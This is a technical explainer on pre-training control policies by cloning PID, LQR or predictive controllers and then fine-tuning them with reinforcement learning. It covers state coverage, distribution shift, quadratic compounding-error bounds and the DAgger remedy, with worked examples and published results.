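# Why a policy pre-trained on controller demonstrations is unprepared for the states it meets in reinforcement learning

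## Training in two stages: copy a controller, then learn by trial and error

Engineers can train a neural network to run a physical or simulated system, such as a chemical reactor or a robot arm, in two stages. They first pre-train it by recording an existing controller and fitting the network to the recordings, so that it gives roughly the same action in the same situation. Then the network runs the system itself and improves by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. Copying is an easy way to give the network basic competence, and trial and error should then make it perform better than the controller.

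The problem arises when training switches from copying to trial and error. The recordings contain only situations that the controller got into, and a network that is still learning soon gets into others.

### States, actions and policies

An episode has T steps, t = 0, 1, …, T − 1, and T is called the horizon. At each step the system is in a state s_t, a list of quantities that, together with the action a_t, determine what is likely to happen next. In a reactor, the state might be temperatures and concentrations, and the action might be a flow of cooling water. The system then moves to a new state s_{t+1} and yields a reward r(s_t, a_t). Control engineers usually minimize a cost instead, which is equivalent to maximizing its negative as a reward. For example, *Integrating process design and control using reinforcement learning* (Sachio, Mowbray and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to hold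 the liquid in a tank at a target volume while the inflow rises and falls. The reward at each step is minus ten times the squared gap between the actual and target volumes.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, and π(s) denotes that action. The expert controller is π_E, and the network is π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable weights. The measure of a policy is the total reward it can expect over an episode:

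$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Many implementations also multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below one, so that earlier rewards count more.

One more quantity matters for everything that follows. The state distribution d_π records how often each state comes up when π is the policy in charge:

$$d_\pi(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi),\qquad J(\pi)=T\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

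The right-hand formula only regroups the sum, but it shows that a policy is scored only on the states it visits. Changing the weights therefore changes both the policy's actions and the states in which those actions count. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted version of the same distribution and point out that a policy can maximize such a score without acting well in every state, since it may never reach some of them.

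### Three kinds of controller

The commonest expert is the PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative). It looks at the error e_t, the gap between a target and a measurement, and adds up three terms:

$$a_t=K_p\,e_t+K_i\sum_{j\le t}e_j+K_d\,(e_t-e_{t-1})$$

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes PID as dominant in the layer of a plant that holds process variables at their set values, though its performance depends on good tuning of the three gains. According to *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), PID is good at rejecting disturbances and following a target.

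A PID controller's action depends on past errors as well as the present one, so a network that copies it needs enough of the past in its input to work those errors out. Otherwise the same input appears in the recordings with different actions. The tank network of Sachio and colleagues receives the current and previous volume, which is enough to imitate a controller that has no integral term.

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t, and that the cost is quadratic in the state and action. The best policy for this problem is a_t = −K s_t, and an engineer can compute the matrix K once, in advance. Real systems are seldom linear, so the model is usually an approximation around one operating point, and K is reliable only near that point.

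Model predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by solving an optimization problem while the system runs, rather than using a formula computed in advance. Reiter and colleagues describe a controller that starts from the current state and uses a model to predict how the system would respond to a sequence of future actions. Among the sequences that respect the limits on states and actions, it finds the one with the lowest predicted cost. It applies only the first action, then observes the new state and solves the problem again. This handles constraints well, but the repeated optimization can be too slow for the hardware, which is often why MPC is replaced with a network.

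### Behavior cloning

Fitting the network to the recordings is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct answers. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the same procedure for human experts and for MPC. The demonstrations supply N pairs (s_i, a_i). Where actions are continuous, like a flow rate or a torque, the usual loss is the mean squared error between the network's output μ_θ(s) and the recorded action:

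$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\mu_\theta(s_i)-a_i\big\|^2\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_E}}\big\|\mu_\theta(s)-\pi_E(s)\big\|^2$$

Where the network chooses from a finite list of actions, the usual loss is the log-loss, which is small when the network gives high probability to the action the expert took:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\;\approx\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_E}}\log\pi_\theta\big(\pi_E(s)\mid s\big)$$

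If the policy is a normal distribution with mean μ_θ(s) and a fixed spread σ, its log-loss equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so minimizing one also minimizes the other.

Reiter and colleagues note that squared error ignores the cost function that the controller was built to minimize. A valve setting that is off by two percent adds the same amount to the loss whether the error barely affects the system or destabilizes it. Both losses also average only over d_{π_E}, the distribution of states the expert visits, so a state that the expert never visits adds nothing to the loss, whatever the network would do there.

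### Fine-tuning with an actor and a critic

The fitted network, or clone, now controls the system. For continuous actions, it usually outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution and draws its action from that distribution. The spread provides the exploration noise. Without it, the policy would always take the same action in a given state and never try others that might be better.

Most current methods train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates future reward, for example as Q(s, a), the total to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. After each step the critic compares its estimate with the reward that actually came in plus its own estimate for the next state, and moves toward that sum. The actor then changes its weights along the policy gradient:

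$$\nabla_\theta J\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta},\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)\big]$$

The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus its average over the current policy's actions in s. Training makes actions that turn out better than average more likely and the others less likely. The expectation is now over d_{π_θ}, the distribution of states the learner itself visits. Cloning alone does not train a critic, so unless engineers prepare one separately, fine-tuning begins with value estimates that are close to guesses.

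Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are two actor-critic algorithms used often in this field. PPO collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, updates on it and throws it away. It also limits each update. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20 percent, in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further does not improve the objective. SAC adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. It also keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, so in principle it needs fewer steps on the real system, though this varies in practice. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) compared the two in a quick test on one environment, the control of industrial air compressors. PPO converged much faster, and SAC failed to converge reliably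 even after some tuning.

### The recipe in process control

Process engineers have written the two stages down as an explicit procedure. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, propose it as a "hot start". An untrained policy explores at random, which costs a great deal of computation, so they suggest first fitting the policy to data from a PID or predictive controller. Sachio and colleagues spell out the steps. In pre-training they

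1. run the demonstration controller, for example a PID, and record its states and actions;
2. compute the action the network would have taken in each recorded state;
3. adjust the network to shrink the difference, and repeat.

Step 2 only compares the network's actions with the controller's and never applies them to the process, so the trajectory is still the one the controller produced. The stated aim is only that the network return an action close to the recorded one when it is in a state close to a recorded one.

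Then the network goes into the environment. Sachio and colleagues use REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which has no critic. They run M episodes with the current policy, add up the total reward G_m of each, subtract the average b, and update with step size α:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(G_m-b)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^m\mid s_t^m)$$

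Every action in a better-than-average episode becomes more likely. They remark that PPO could take the place of this step.

For the tank, the demonstrations came from a controller with only proportional and derivative terms, and the fine-tuned policy outperformed it. Over 1,000 simulations with 2 percent measurement noise, the controller's average error was about twice the network's. The network also handled inflow swings of up to 3.84 cubic meters per second, against 2.69 for an earlier design that used a form of predictive control. It is unclear how much the cloning contributed, because Sachio and colleagues give no comparison with a network trained from scratch. Their other test, a heated reactor that had to stay below 450 kelvin, used no demonstrations. A PID controller would have needed elaborate changes to respect the temperature limit, and demonstrations were meant to provide a quick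 start. The reactor policy stayed within the limit without them.

### Fewer trials and fewer dangerous actions

A policy cloned from a controller can begin trial and error near the controller's level and use its trials to improve. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what training involves without this first stage. It tested SAC and two related algorithms on a simulated industrial plant, and each round of training began with 10,000 random actions to fill the replay buffer, followed by 25,000 steps of learning. In a simulator, the random actions only take computing time, but on a real plant, they would be applied to physical equipment for more than a quarter of the run. Schoellig and colleagues call actor-critic methods extremely data hungry and say they lack safety guarantees.

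Bloor and colleagues' survey describes a network that Gil and colleagues trained to control the acidity of open photobioreactors, which are tanks for growing algae. They first trained it on the trajectories of a PID controller, then fine-tuned it daily on the real installation. According to the survey, the network tracked its target better and with less control effort.

*Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) compares a pre-trained agent with one trained from scratch, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training. The system is a simulated batch reactor with one action, the flow of cooling water. The expert is an iterative learning controller, which corrects its actions from one batch to the next. The pre-trained agent performed fairly well from its first batch online, while plain PPO with identical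 settings did badly early on and never caught up. However, the expert stayed connected during the pre-trained agent's online training, and the reactor received a weighted mix of both actions. The expert's share grew when the two disagreed and faded as training went on. The reward also penalized disagreement. I would not credit the early safety to pre-training on this evidence, since mixing in more of the expert's action whenever the network strays would produce much of it alone.

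That design also reflects Lin and colleagues' expectation that a network trained to match the expert might still act unsafely once it explored. The tank example shows why. A competent controller keeps the volume near the target, so the recordings hold many states with a small error and hardly any with the tank almost empty. Suppose a network copies the controller perfectly in the recorded states but opens the outlet wide when the tank is nearly dry. Its cloning loss is zero, the same as a flawless copy's, and further training on the same recordings would not distinguish the two. Fine-tuning then adds noise to the actions and changes the weights after every batch of experience. Both push the system away from the recorded states, so a policy with near-zero loss can be untested in most of the states it will soon visit. This mismatch between the demonstrations' state distribution and the learner's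 own is called distribution shift.

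## State coverage: how the learning policy leaves the demonstrated region

State coverage is the extent to which the demonstrations contain the states that the policy later visits. One way to measure it is to compare the learner's state distribution with the controller's and take the largest ratio over all states:

$$C=\sup_s\frac{d_{\pi_\theta}(s)}{d_{\pi_E}(s)}$$

If the learner visits some state five times as often as the controller did, C is at least five. If it visits a state that the controller never reached, C is infinite. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, use this ratio to relate a clone's error on the recordings to its performance when it acts. Let ℓ(s) be the error in state s, and let ε be its average over the demonstrations. When C is finite,

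$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}[\ell(s)]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_E}}\!\left[\frac{d_{\pi_\theta}(s)}{d_{\pi_E}(s)}\,\ell(s)\right]\le C\,\varepsilon$$

If C is five, a clone that errs 1 percent of the time on the recordings errs at most 5 percent of the time in the states it reaches itself. If C is infinite, a small error rate ε on the recordings does not limit how often the clone errs in those states.

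This differs from ordinary generalization. Engineers usually test a clone on recordings held out of training. Those states are new to the network but come from the same distribution as the training states, so C is one and the test measures only ε. That is a fair test for an image classifier, whose answers don't affect which image comes next, but a policy's actions do affect its next input. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, points out that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is running, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it meets.

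When the ratio is large because the controller rarely visited a state, engineers can give those few recordings more weight. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo and Lee, 2026) does this with estimated ratios, for datasets skewed by biased collection or incomplete trajectories. When the ratio is infinite, reweighting cannot help because there are no recordings of the state.

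### Three causes of departure

The learner can leave the demonstrated states because of its own errors, exploration noise or policy updates. Better cloning only reduces the errors.

If the clone sets a valve slightly wrong, the temperature changes slightly, and the clone then has to respond to a temperature that the controller may never have encountered. Its states can drift further from the controller's over the episode. A copy of a PID controller needs some history among its inputs, and Spencer and colleagues describe how this drift can get worse when that history includes the policy's own past actions. In recordings of a human driver, the previous action almost always predicts the present one, so a cloned car learns to repeat its last action and keeps braking once it has braked by mistake.

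Exploration noise alters the policy's actions from the first step of fine-tuning, even if the clone is perfect. *Accelerating Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations via Policy Constraints and Q-Ensemble* (2023) illustrates the effect with a plot of the states visited by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The clone's states overlap with the expert's, while those of a more random policy spread well away from them. The plot reduces 11 dimensions to two, so its distances are only approximate.

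Policy updates shift the state distribution more permanently. Fine-tuning only helps if it changes the policy, and a better policy may pass through different states. Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, simulated a landing on the comet 67P. Their expert solution made one and a half revolutions relative to the rotating comet and took 15.7 hours. A policy trained by reinforcement learning from random weights made half a revolution, took 11.6 hours and used slightly less fuel. A clone of the expert would have to fly through undemonstrated states to learn that route.

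### Why a good controller leaves a narrow record

As with the tank, a good controller removes deviations quickly, so its recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A system with a single state variable shows how much this matters:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t,\qquad u_t=-0.9\,x_t$$

Without control, any deviation from the target of zero grows by 20 percent per step. With the controller, x_{t+1} = 0.3 x_t, so the deviation shrinks by 70 percent per step. If every demonstration starts within 0.1 of zero, the state is within 0.03 after one step and within 0.009 after two. In an episode of 20 recorded states, at least 19 are therefore within 0.03 of zero. More episodes of this kind would only add more states near zero, while a controller that reduced the deviation more slowly would produce more varied states.

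Now suppose the clone is a nearest-neighbor policy, which finds the closest recorded state and repeats the action taken there. With dense recordings it has almost no error inside the demonstrated range. Above 0.1, however, the closest recorded state is always the one at the edge, so the clone always outputs −0.09:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t-0.09\qquad (x_t>0.1)$$

At x = 0.45 the constant action exactly cancels the growth. Below that point the state returns to the demonstrated range, but slowly. From 0.4, the clone takes 11 steps to get there, while the controller takes two. Above 0.45 the state grows by more at each step, for example from 0.5 to 0.51, 0.522 and 0.536. The same happens below zero with the signs reversed.

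Without noise, this clone would pass any test that started within 0.1 of zero, because it would never leave the range. Fine-tuning adds exploration noise, and if that noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a single step from zero has about a 13 percent chance of landing more than 0.45 away. From there the clone's own actions can no longer bring the system back, though noise in the right direction still might.

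The clone's mistakes are not what takes it out of the range here. If the same noise acted on the controller itself, the state would settle into a normal distribution with standard deviation

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1-0.3^2}}\approx 0.314$$

With this noise, the controller would spend about 75 percent of its time outside the demonstrated range and about 15 percent beyond 0.45, where it would recover but the clone would not. With a tenth of the noise, either one would stay inside the range more than 99 percent of the time, but the trials would include only actions very close to those the controller already takes.

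### Coverage matters only together with extrapolation

Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to the same recordings instead. Any two different recorded states determine the line u = −0.9x exactly, and it is correct everywhere, including at x = 0.5 or x = 50. Even an inaccurate line keeps the system stable if it passes through zero with a slope between −2.2 and −0.2. The straight-line clone and the nearest-neighbor clone have the same data, the same missing states and practically the same loss. Missing coverage therefore does harm only when the policy also extrapolates badly.

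Spencer and colleagues call a problem easy when the expert is among the policies the learner can represent, because enough data should then recover it. In the example, a large neural network can represent u = −0.9x, but it may not recover it, because it can also represent many functions that match it on every recorded state and differ elsewhere. A straight-line policy succeeds because only one line fits the data. The straight line would fail for a predictive controller that behaves differently near a constraint if all the recordings came from far inside the limits.

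How a neural network extrapolates depends on its design. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network outside its training data continues its behavior from the edge of that data, which may be a sloping line or a constant output from saturated units. In the scalar example, a line with roughly the right slope would be safe, but a constant would not.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs. Across eight image and text datasets, predictions tended toward a constant as inputs moved further from the training data. The constant was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average training target. In the scalar example with symmetric starts, the average action is zero, so a clone that behaved this way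 would stop controlling the system far from the demonstrations, where control is most needed. None of the eight datasets involved control, and the paper also reports exceptions, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't predict how any particular policy will behave.

Diffusion policies, a common choice for robot arms, may behave like the nearest-neighbor clone. They generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence, but He, Liu and Sznaier Camps (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, hypothesize that they find the closest training image and recall the actions that went with it. When the researchers showed such a policy pictures of cats and dogs, it still produced an action sequence from its training data. They regard this memorization as beneficial because it produces a dexterous robot from few demonstrations. It is less attractive for fine-tuning, where the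 robot will need actions that are not in the training data.

### The cost of covering a continuous space

In one dimension the gap is cheap to close: 100 recordings spaced 0.01 apart would cover the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The cost rises steeply with dimension. Suppose the controller's action changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. A nearest-neighbor clone with a recording within distance δ of every state then errs by at most Lδ. Guaranteeing this over a box with d sides of length R takes on the order of

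$$\left(\frac{R}{\delta}\right)^{d}$$

recordings. Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that researchers often use as a test, has 17 state variables. Ten intervals per variable make 10^17 cells, while four demonstrations of 1,000 steps visit at most 4,000 of them.

Most of those cells are combinations of joint angles and speeds that never occur, so the demonstrations don't need to cover them all. But even a narrow band around the demonstrated path takes a lot of data to cover, because in 17 dimensions a cell and its immediate neighbors number 3^17, or about 129 million. The data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions if we assume only that nearby states need similar actions. If we also know that the controller is linear, a = −Ks, then 17 linearly independent states and their actions are enough to determine K.

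Recording more demonstrations of the same kind soon stops helping. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a large vision-and-language model on a motion planner's demonstrations of a simulated arm putting objects into receptacles. Performance leveled off at about 16,000 demonstrations, though they tried up to 64,000. They also briefly trained the model on 140 demonstrations and then used PPO. Under the training conditions, this version matched the best model trained only on demonstrations, and it did 42.6 percent better with unseen objects and tables.

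These results are consistent with a coverage explanation. The clone's paths stayed close to the planner's, while reinforcement learning took the arm through a wider workspace. The PPO policy learned to recover from failed grasps, whereas the clone continued as if the grasp had worked. PPO outperformed the clone most when positions changed or the object moved mid-episode, but had no advantage when only textures and visual noise changed. Coverage could explain this difference, since trial and error exposes the policy to new positions but not to new textures. However, reinforcement learning also changes the training objective, and no experiment isolated the effect of coverage by training a clone on planner actions for the wider set of states.

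### What happens to a cloned walker and to cloned spacecraft

*Accelerating Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations via Policy Constraints and Q-Ensemble*, the 2023 paper with the Hopper plot, also fine-tuned a cloned policy on Walker2d. It compared a policy cloned from four expert trajectories of at most 1,000 steps with one that started from random weights. Both were trained with TD3, an actor-critic method that explores by adding noise to a deterministic policy. The cloned policy's reward fell rapidly early in training. The paper attributes the drop to the critic, which had to estimate the value of unfamiliar states and actions and misdirected the policy's updates. The experiment does not show how much of the drop came from states missing from the demonstrations, because cloning leaves the critic untrained in the demonstrated states too.

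The clone was still a useful starting point. With ten critics instead of TD3's usual two, training from the clone took 260,000 steps to consistently exceed a reference score on Walker2d, while training from scratch took 410,000. After 500,000 steps, the cloned version scored 1.20 times the reference, compared with 1.09 from scratch. It also learned faster on Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but slower on the four-legged Ant, where it needed 380,000 steps compared with 340,000 from scratch.

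Holt and colleagues tested coverage more directly, though without fine-tuning a clone. On four simulated missions, they compared cloned networks with networks trained by PPO from random weights. The clones trained on 240,000 to 400,000 optimal trajectories per mission, each sampled at 100 points. To reduce distribution shift, Holt and colleagues had generated these trajectories with deviations of several sizes around one optimal solution. They ran each network 200 times under each of four kinds of disturbance. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target with an acceptable position and velocity, first for the clone and then for reinforcement learning.

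| Mission | Altered start | Missed thrust | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a circular orbit | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 93 | 98 / 100 | 84.5 / 98.5 |
| Earth to Mars | 4 / 100 | 2.5 / 93.5 | 7.5 / 100 | 0.5 / 87 |
| Landing on asteroid Psyche | 22 / 100 | 64.5 / 92.5 | 82 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Landing on comet 67P | 100 / 100 | 19 / 96 | 0 / 74.5 | 100 / 100 |

On the transfer to a circular orbit, the cloned policy performed almost as well under disturbances as the reinforcement learning policy. Without disturbances, it was closer to the optimum, arriving 0.30 percent late compared with 0.91 percent for reinforcement learning. A wide enough set of demonstrations can evidently be sufficient.

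The failures elsewhere have several causes. The Mars clone arrived too fast even without disturbances, at about 1,500 meters per second relative to its target when the limit was 1,000. All its demonstrations also ended at one fixed arrival time and place, so it had no information about where Mars would be if it arrived early. The link to coverage is clearest on 67P, where navigation errors carried the spacecraft well outside the training trajectories and none of the clone's runs succeeded. But the clone touched down 102 meters from its target even without disturbances, so poor accuracy may also have contributed.

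The comparison also favors reinforcement learning because PPO trained with random starts and random actions, conditions similar to those of the test. The clones also used sine activation functions while the other networks used a smooth ramp, so they probably extrapolate differently. The results are good evidence that clones can be fragile outside their data, but the size of the gap does not reflect coverage alone.

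### Widening the data with lower-quality demonstrations

The easiest way to widen a dataset is to add noisy copies of its states, but the copies also need suitable actions. In *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) clone a predictive controller for walking robots into a policy, then train that policy further. During cloning, they pair noisy copies of each recorded state with the original action. They note that this broadens the inputs without supplying the actions needed for recovery.

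In the scalar example, adding noise to the recorded states while keeping the recorded actions can make the system unstable. If the noise has twice the spread of the recorded states, the best-fitting line has a slope of −0.18 instead of −0.9. The system then obeys x_{t+1} = 1.02 x_t and is unstable everywhere. Noise added while the controller is running does not cause this problem, because the controller responds to it. The harm is probably smaller on the walking robots, because their actions are target joint positions, and repeating a recorded action still pulls the joints toward the recorded posture.

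Recordings of worse controllers supply real actions in more states, and those actions need not be good. At x = 0.5, a sluggish controller with u = −0.5x applies −0.25, which brings the state down to 0.35, while the nearest-neighbor clone applies only −0.09 and the state rises.

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, use such supplementary demonstrations on four simulated robots. They combine expert recordings with data from policies that range from fairly good to random. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability d(s, a) that a recorded pair came from the expert. The policy then minimizes a weighted log-loss:

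$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{d(s,a)}{1-d(s,a)}$$

Yoon and Seo added noise to the state during testing to push the policies off the demonstrated states. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Without noise, plain cloning scored 109 on Walker2d and the weighted version did equally well. At a noise level of 0.2, plain cloning fell to 1.3 and the weighted version to 48.6. The pattern was the same on the other three robots.

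The variety of the extra data mattered more than its quality. At the same noise level, the Walker2d score was 11.3 when the supplementary data came only from the best of the lower-quality sets. It rose to 35.0 and then 41.0 as Yoon and Seo added two weaker sets, and to 48.6 when they added data from a random policy.

It is less clear why the weighting works so far from the expert's states. A perfect discriminator would give zero weight to any state the expert never visits, and the policy would learn nothing there. Yoon and Seo limit the discriminator's output to between 0.01 and 0.99, which gives every pair at least a small weight. The policy may therefore be copying mediocre behavior in undemonstrated states, and that would often be enough to recover. Random actions alone would not be enough in the scalar example, because they average zero and the state would keep growing.

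Yoon and Seo's method requires supplementary data that extend fairly evenly beyond the expert's states. They also trained the resulting policy further online, under the same kind of noise. Reinforcement learning with the discriminator's output in place of a task reward improved the policy, but further weighted cloning improved it more. They varied the supplementary data only in tests of the offline stage, but results in the 2023 paper hint that variety helps online training too. There, two methods that pre-train both policy and critic on recordings before training online did better with two expert and two imperfect trajectories than with four expert ones, which the paper attributes to the larger region covered.

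### Pre-training on exploration instead of demonstrations

A more radical option is to pre-train without an expert. In *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026) pre-train walking robots on data from a policy whose only task is to explore. Several networks learn to predict the robot's actions, and the policy is rewarded for reaching states where their predictions disagree. This steers it toward movements that the networks have not yet learned to predict.

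The pre-trained network is an inverse dynamics model. Given the robot's recent movements and a desired change in its state, it outputs the action that should produce the change. In the scalar example, the inverse model is u = x_{t+1} − 1.2 x_t, and it can be learned from any sequence of actions, including random ones. The main difficulty in widening a set of demonstrations is that a clone must be trained on what the expert would have done in each new state. An inverse model avoids this because it can be trained on whatever action was taken and its result.

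Fan and colleagues trained the model on 7 million samples per robot and built it into both the actor and the critic. In a two-dimensional projection, the exploration data covered the states that two ordinary PPO runs visited in their first 100 iterations. Such coverage is feasible because untrained policies stumble in similar ways whatever their task.

Across nine tasks and three robots, the pre-trained networks needed 36.2 percent fewer iterations to reach a set level of performance than the same networks with random weights, and their final performance was 4.3 percent better. Part of this speed-up offsets the slower learning of the larger network that the method requires. A smaller, standard network with random weights needed 9.5 percent fewer iterations than the large network with random weights, and on two of the nine tasks it was faster than the pre-trained network.

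Fan and colleagues' method covers more states but does not give the policy the controller's skill. Their policies start with average actions near zero and have to learn each task from reward, so their first episodes lack the competence that makes cloning attractive on a real plant. The method also needs plenty of data. In tests on two climbing tasks, pre-training on 7,000 or 70,000 samples gave worse results than starting from random weights, probably because the model overfitted.

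## Compounding error with discrete actions: quadratic growth and its cure

If a clone reaches states that the controller never visited, the coverage ratio C is infinite and does not limit the harm. For policies that choose from a finite list of actions, the episode length still does. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a clone's loss relative to the expert can grow with the square of the episode length.

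### The quadratic bound

Suppose a controller switches a heater between off, low and high. The clone makes an error whenever it picks a different setting from the controller. The argument has four premises:

1. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so an episode of T steps costs at most T.
2. In the states the controller visits, the clone errs with probability ε, averaged over the steps.
3. Until its first error, the clone has taken the same actions as the controller, so it is still in states that the controller would have reached.
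4. After the first error there is no guarantee at all, so every remaining step may cost 1 more than it would have under the controller.

Let ε_t be the probability of an error at step t in the controller's states. By premise 3, the chance that the first error falls on step t is at most ε_t. Counting the step itself, T − t steps are then left, and each can add at most 1 to the cost:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

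With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, so a clone that is right 99.9 percent of the time could still incur a tenth of the maximum cost of 100. Over 1,000 steps, the same clone has a bound of 1,000, which equals the maximum cost and so guarantees nothing. To keep the bound at 10 over this tenfold longer horizon, ε would have to be a hundred times smaller, or 0.00001.

No better bound follows from these premises. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10 percent chance of error at the first step and none later. If a wrong first action ruins the whole episode, the expected extra cost is exactly 10. If the chance of error is instead spread evenly over the steps, and any error ruins the rest of the episode, the expected extra cost is about 4.9.

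Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a similar example by Kääriäinen. A program predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous symbol, but in use it receives its own last prediction, so an error carries forward until another error cancels it. The expected number of mistakes is

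$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100 this comes to 4.7, compared with 0.1 if the program always received the correct symbol.

Premise 4 makes the bound pessimistic for many real systems. Some are stable without correction, and a clone may generalize well enough to correct a small error. But the bound also understates the difficulty of fine-tuning, where the policy deviates from the controller on purpose. If exploration changes the action at 5 percent of steps, 99.4 percent of 100-step episodes contain at least one deviation. The bound is then 500, five times the maximum cost, however good the clone was.

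### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper already proposed two remedies that train over several rounds while control passes gradually from the expert to the learner. The one that became standard is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced a year later. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert and fit a first policy to the recordings.
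2. Run the current policy and note the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data, and fit a new policy to the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The learner's actions determine which states it visits, so the training states come from d_{π_θ}, as in reinforcement learning. The expert only labels these states with the right action, which the learner receives instead of a reward. Recorded demonstrations cannot supply these labels, so the method needs an expert that is still available to label new states.

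Running a poor early policy can be dangerous, and it can also fill the data with states that a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds and fewer over time. Other variants let a person decide when to take over. *Physical AI* describes one of these, HG-DAgger, in which a human expert takes over when the policy struggles.

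### Recovery cost and the linear bound

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much a single error costs if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. This recovery cost is

$$u=\max_{s,a}\Big[Q_{\pi_E}\big(s,\pi_E(s)\big)-Q_{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big]$$

where Q_{π_E} assumes that the expert acts from the next step on. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε in the states it visits itself. Then

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_\theta)\le u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

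The proof compares a policy that follows the learner for t steps and then the expert with one that follows the learner for t + 1 steps before switching to the expert. The two differ in a single decision, made in a state that the learner reached by itself. If the learner disagrees with the expert there, the loss is at most u. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives the total gap between the learner and the expert, and hence the bound.

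If the expert can undo any error at a total cost of u = 3, the bound for ε = 0.001 and T = 100 is 0.3 instead of 10. If an error is irreversible, as when a reactor overheats and shuts down, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

In the scalar system of the previous section, the controller shrinks any deviation by 70 percent per step. If the loss at each step is the size of the deviation, an error that pushes the state to 0.5 adds 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.045 + …, or about 0.71, to the total loss, however long the episode lasts. Quick corrections like these keep u small, but they also limit the controller's recordings to a narrow range of states. Querying such a controller for actions in the states the policy visits is therefore more useful than relying on its recordings.

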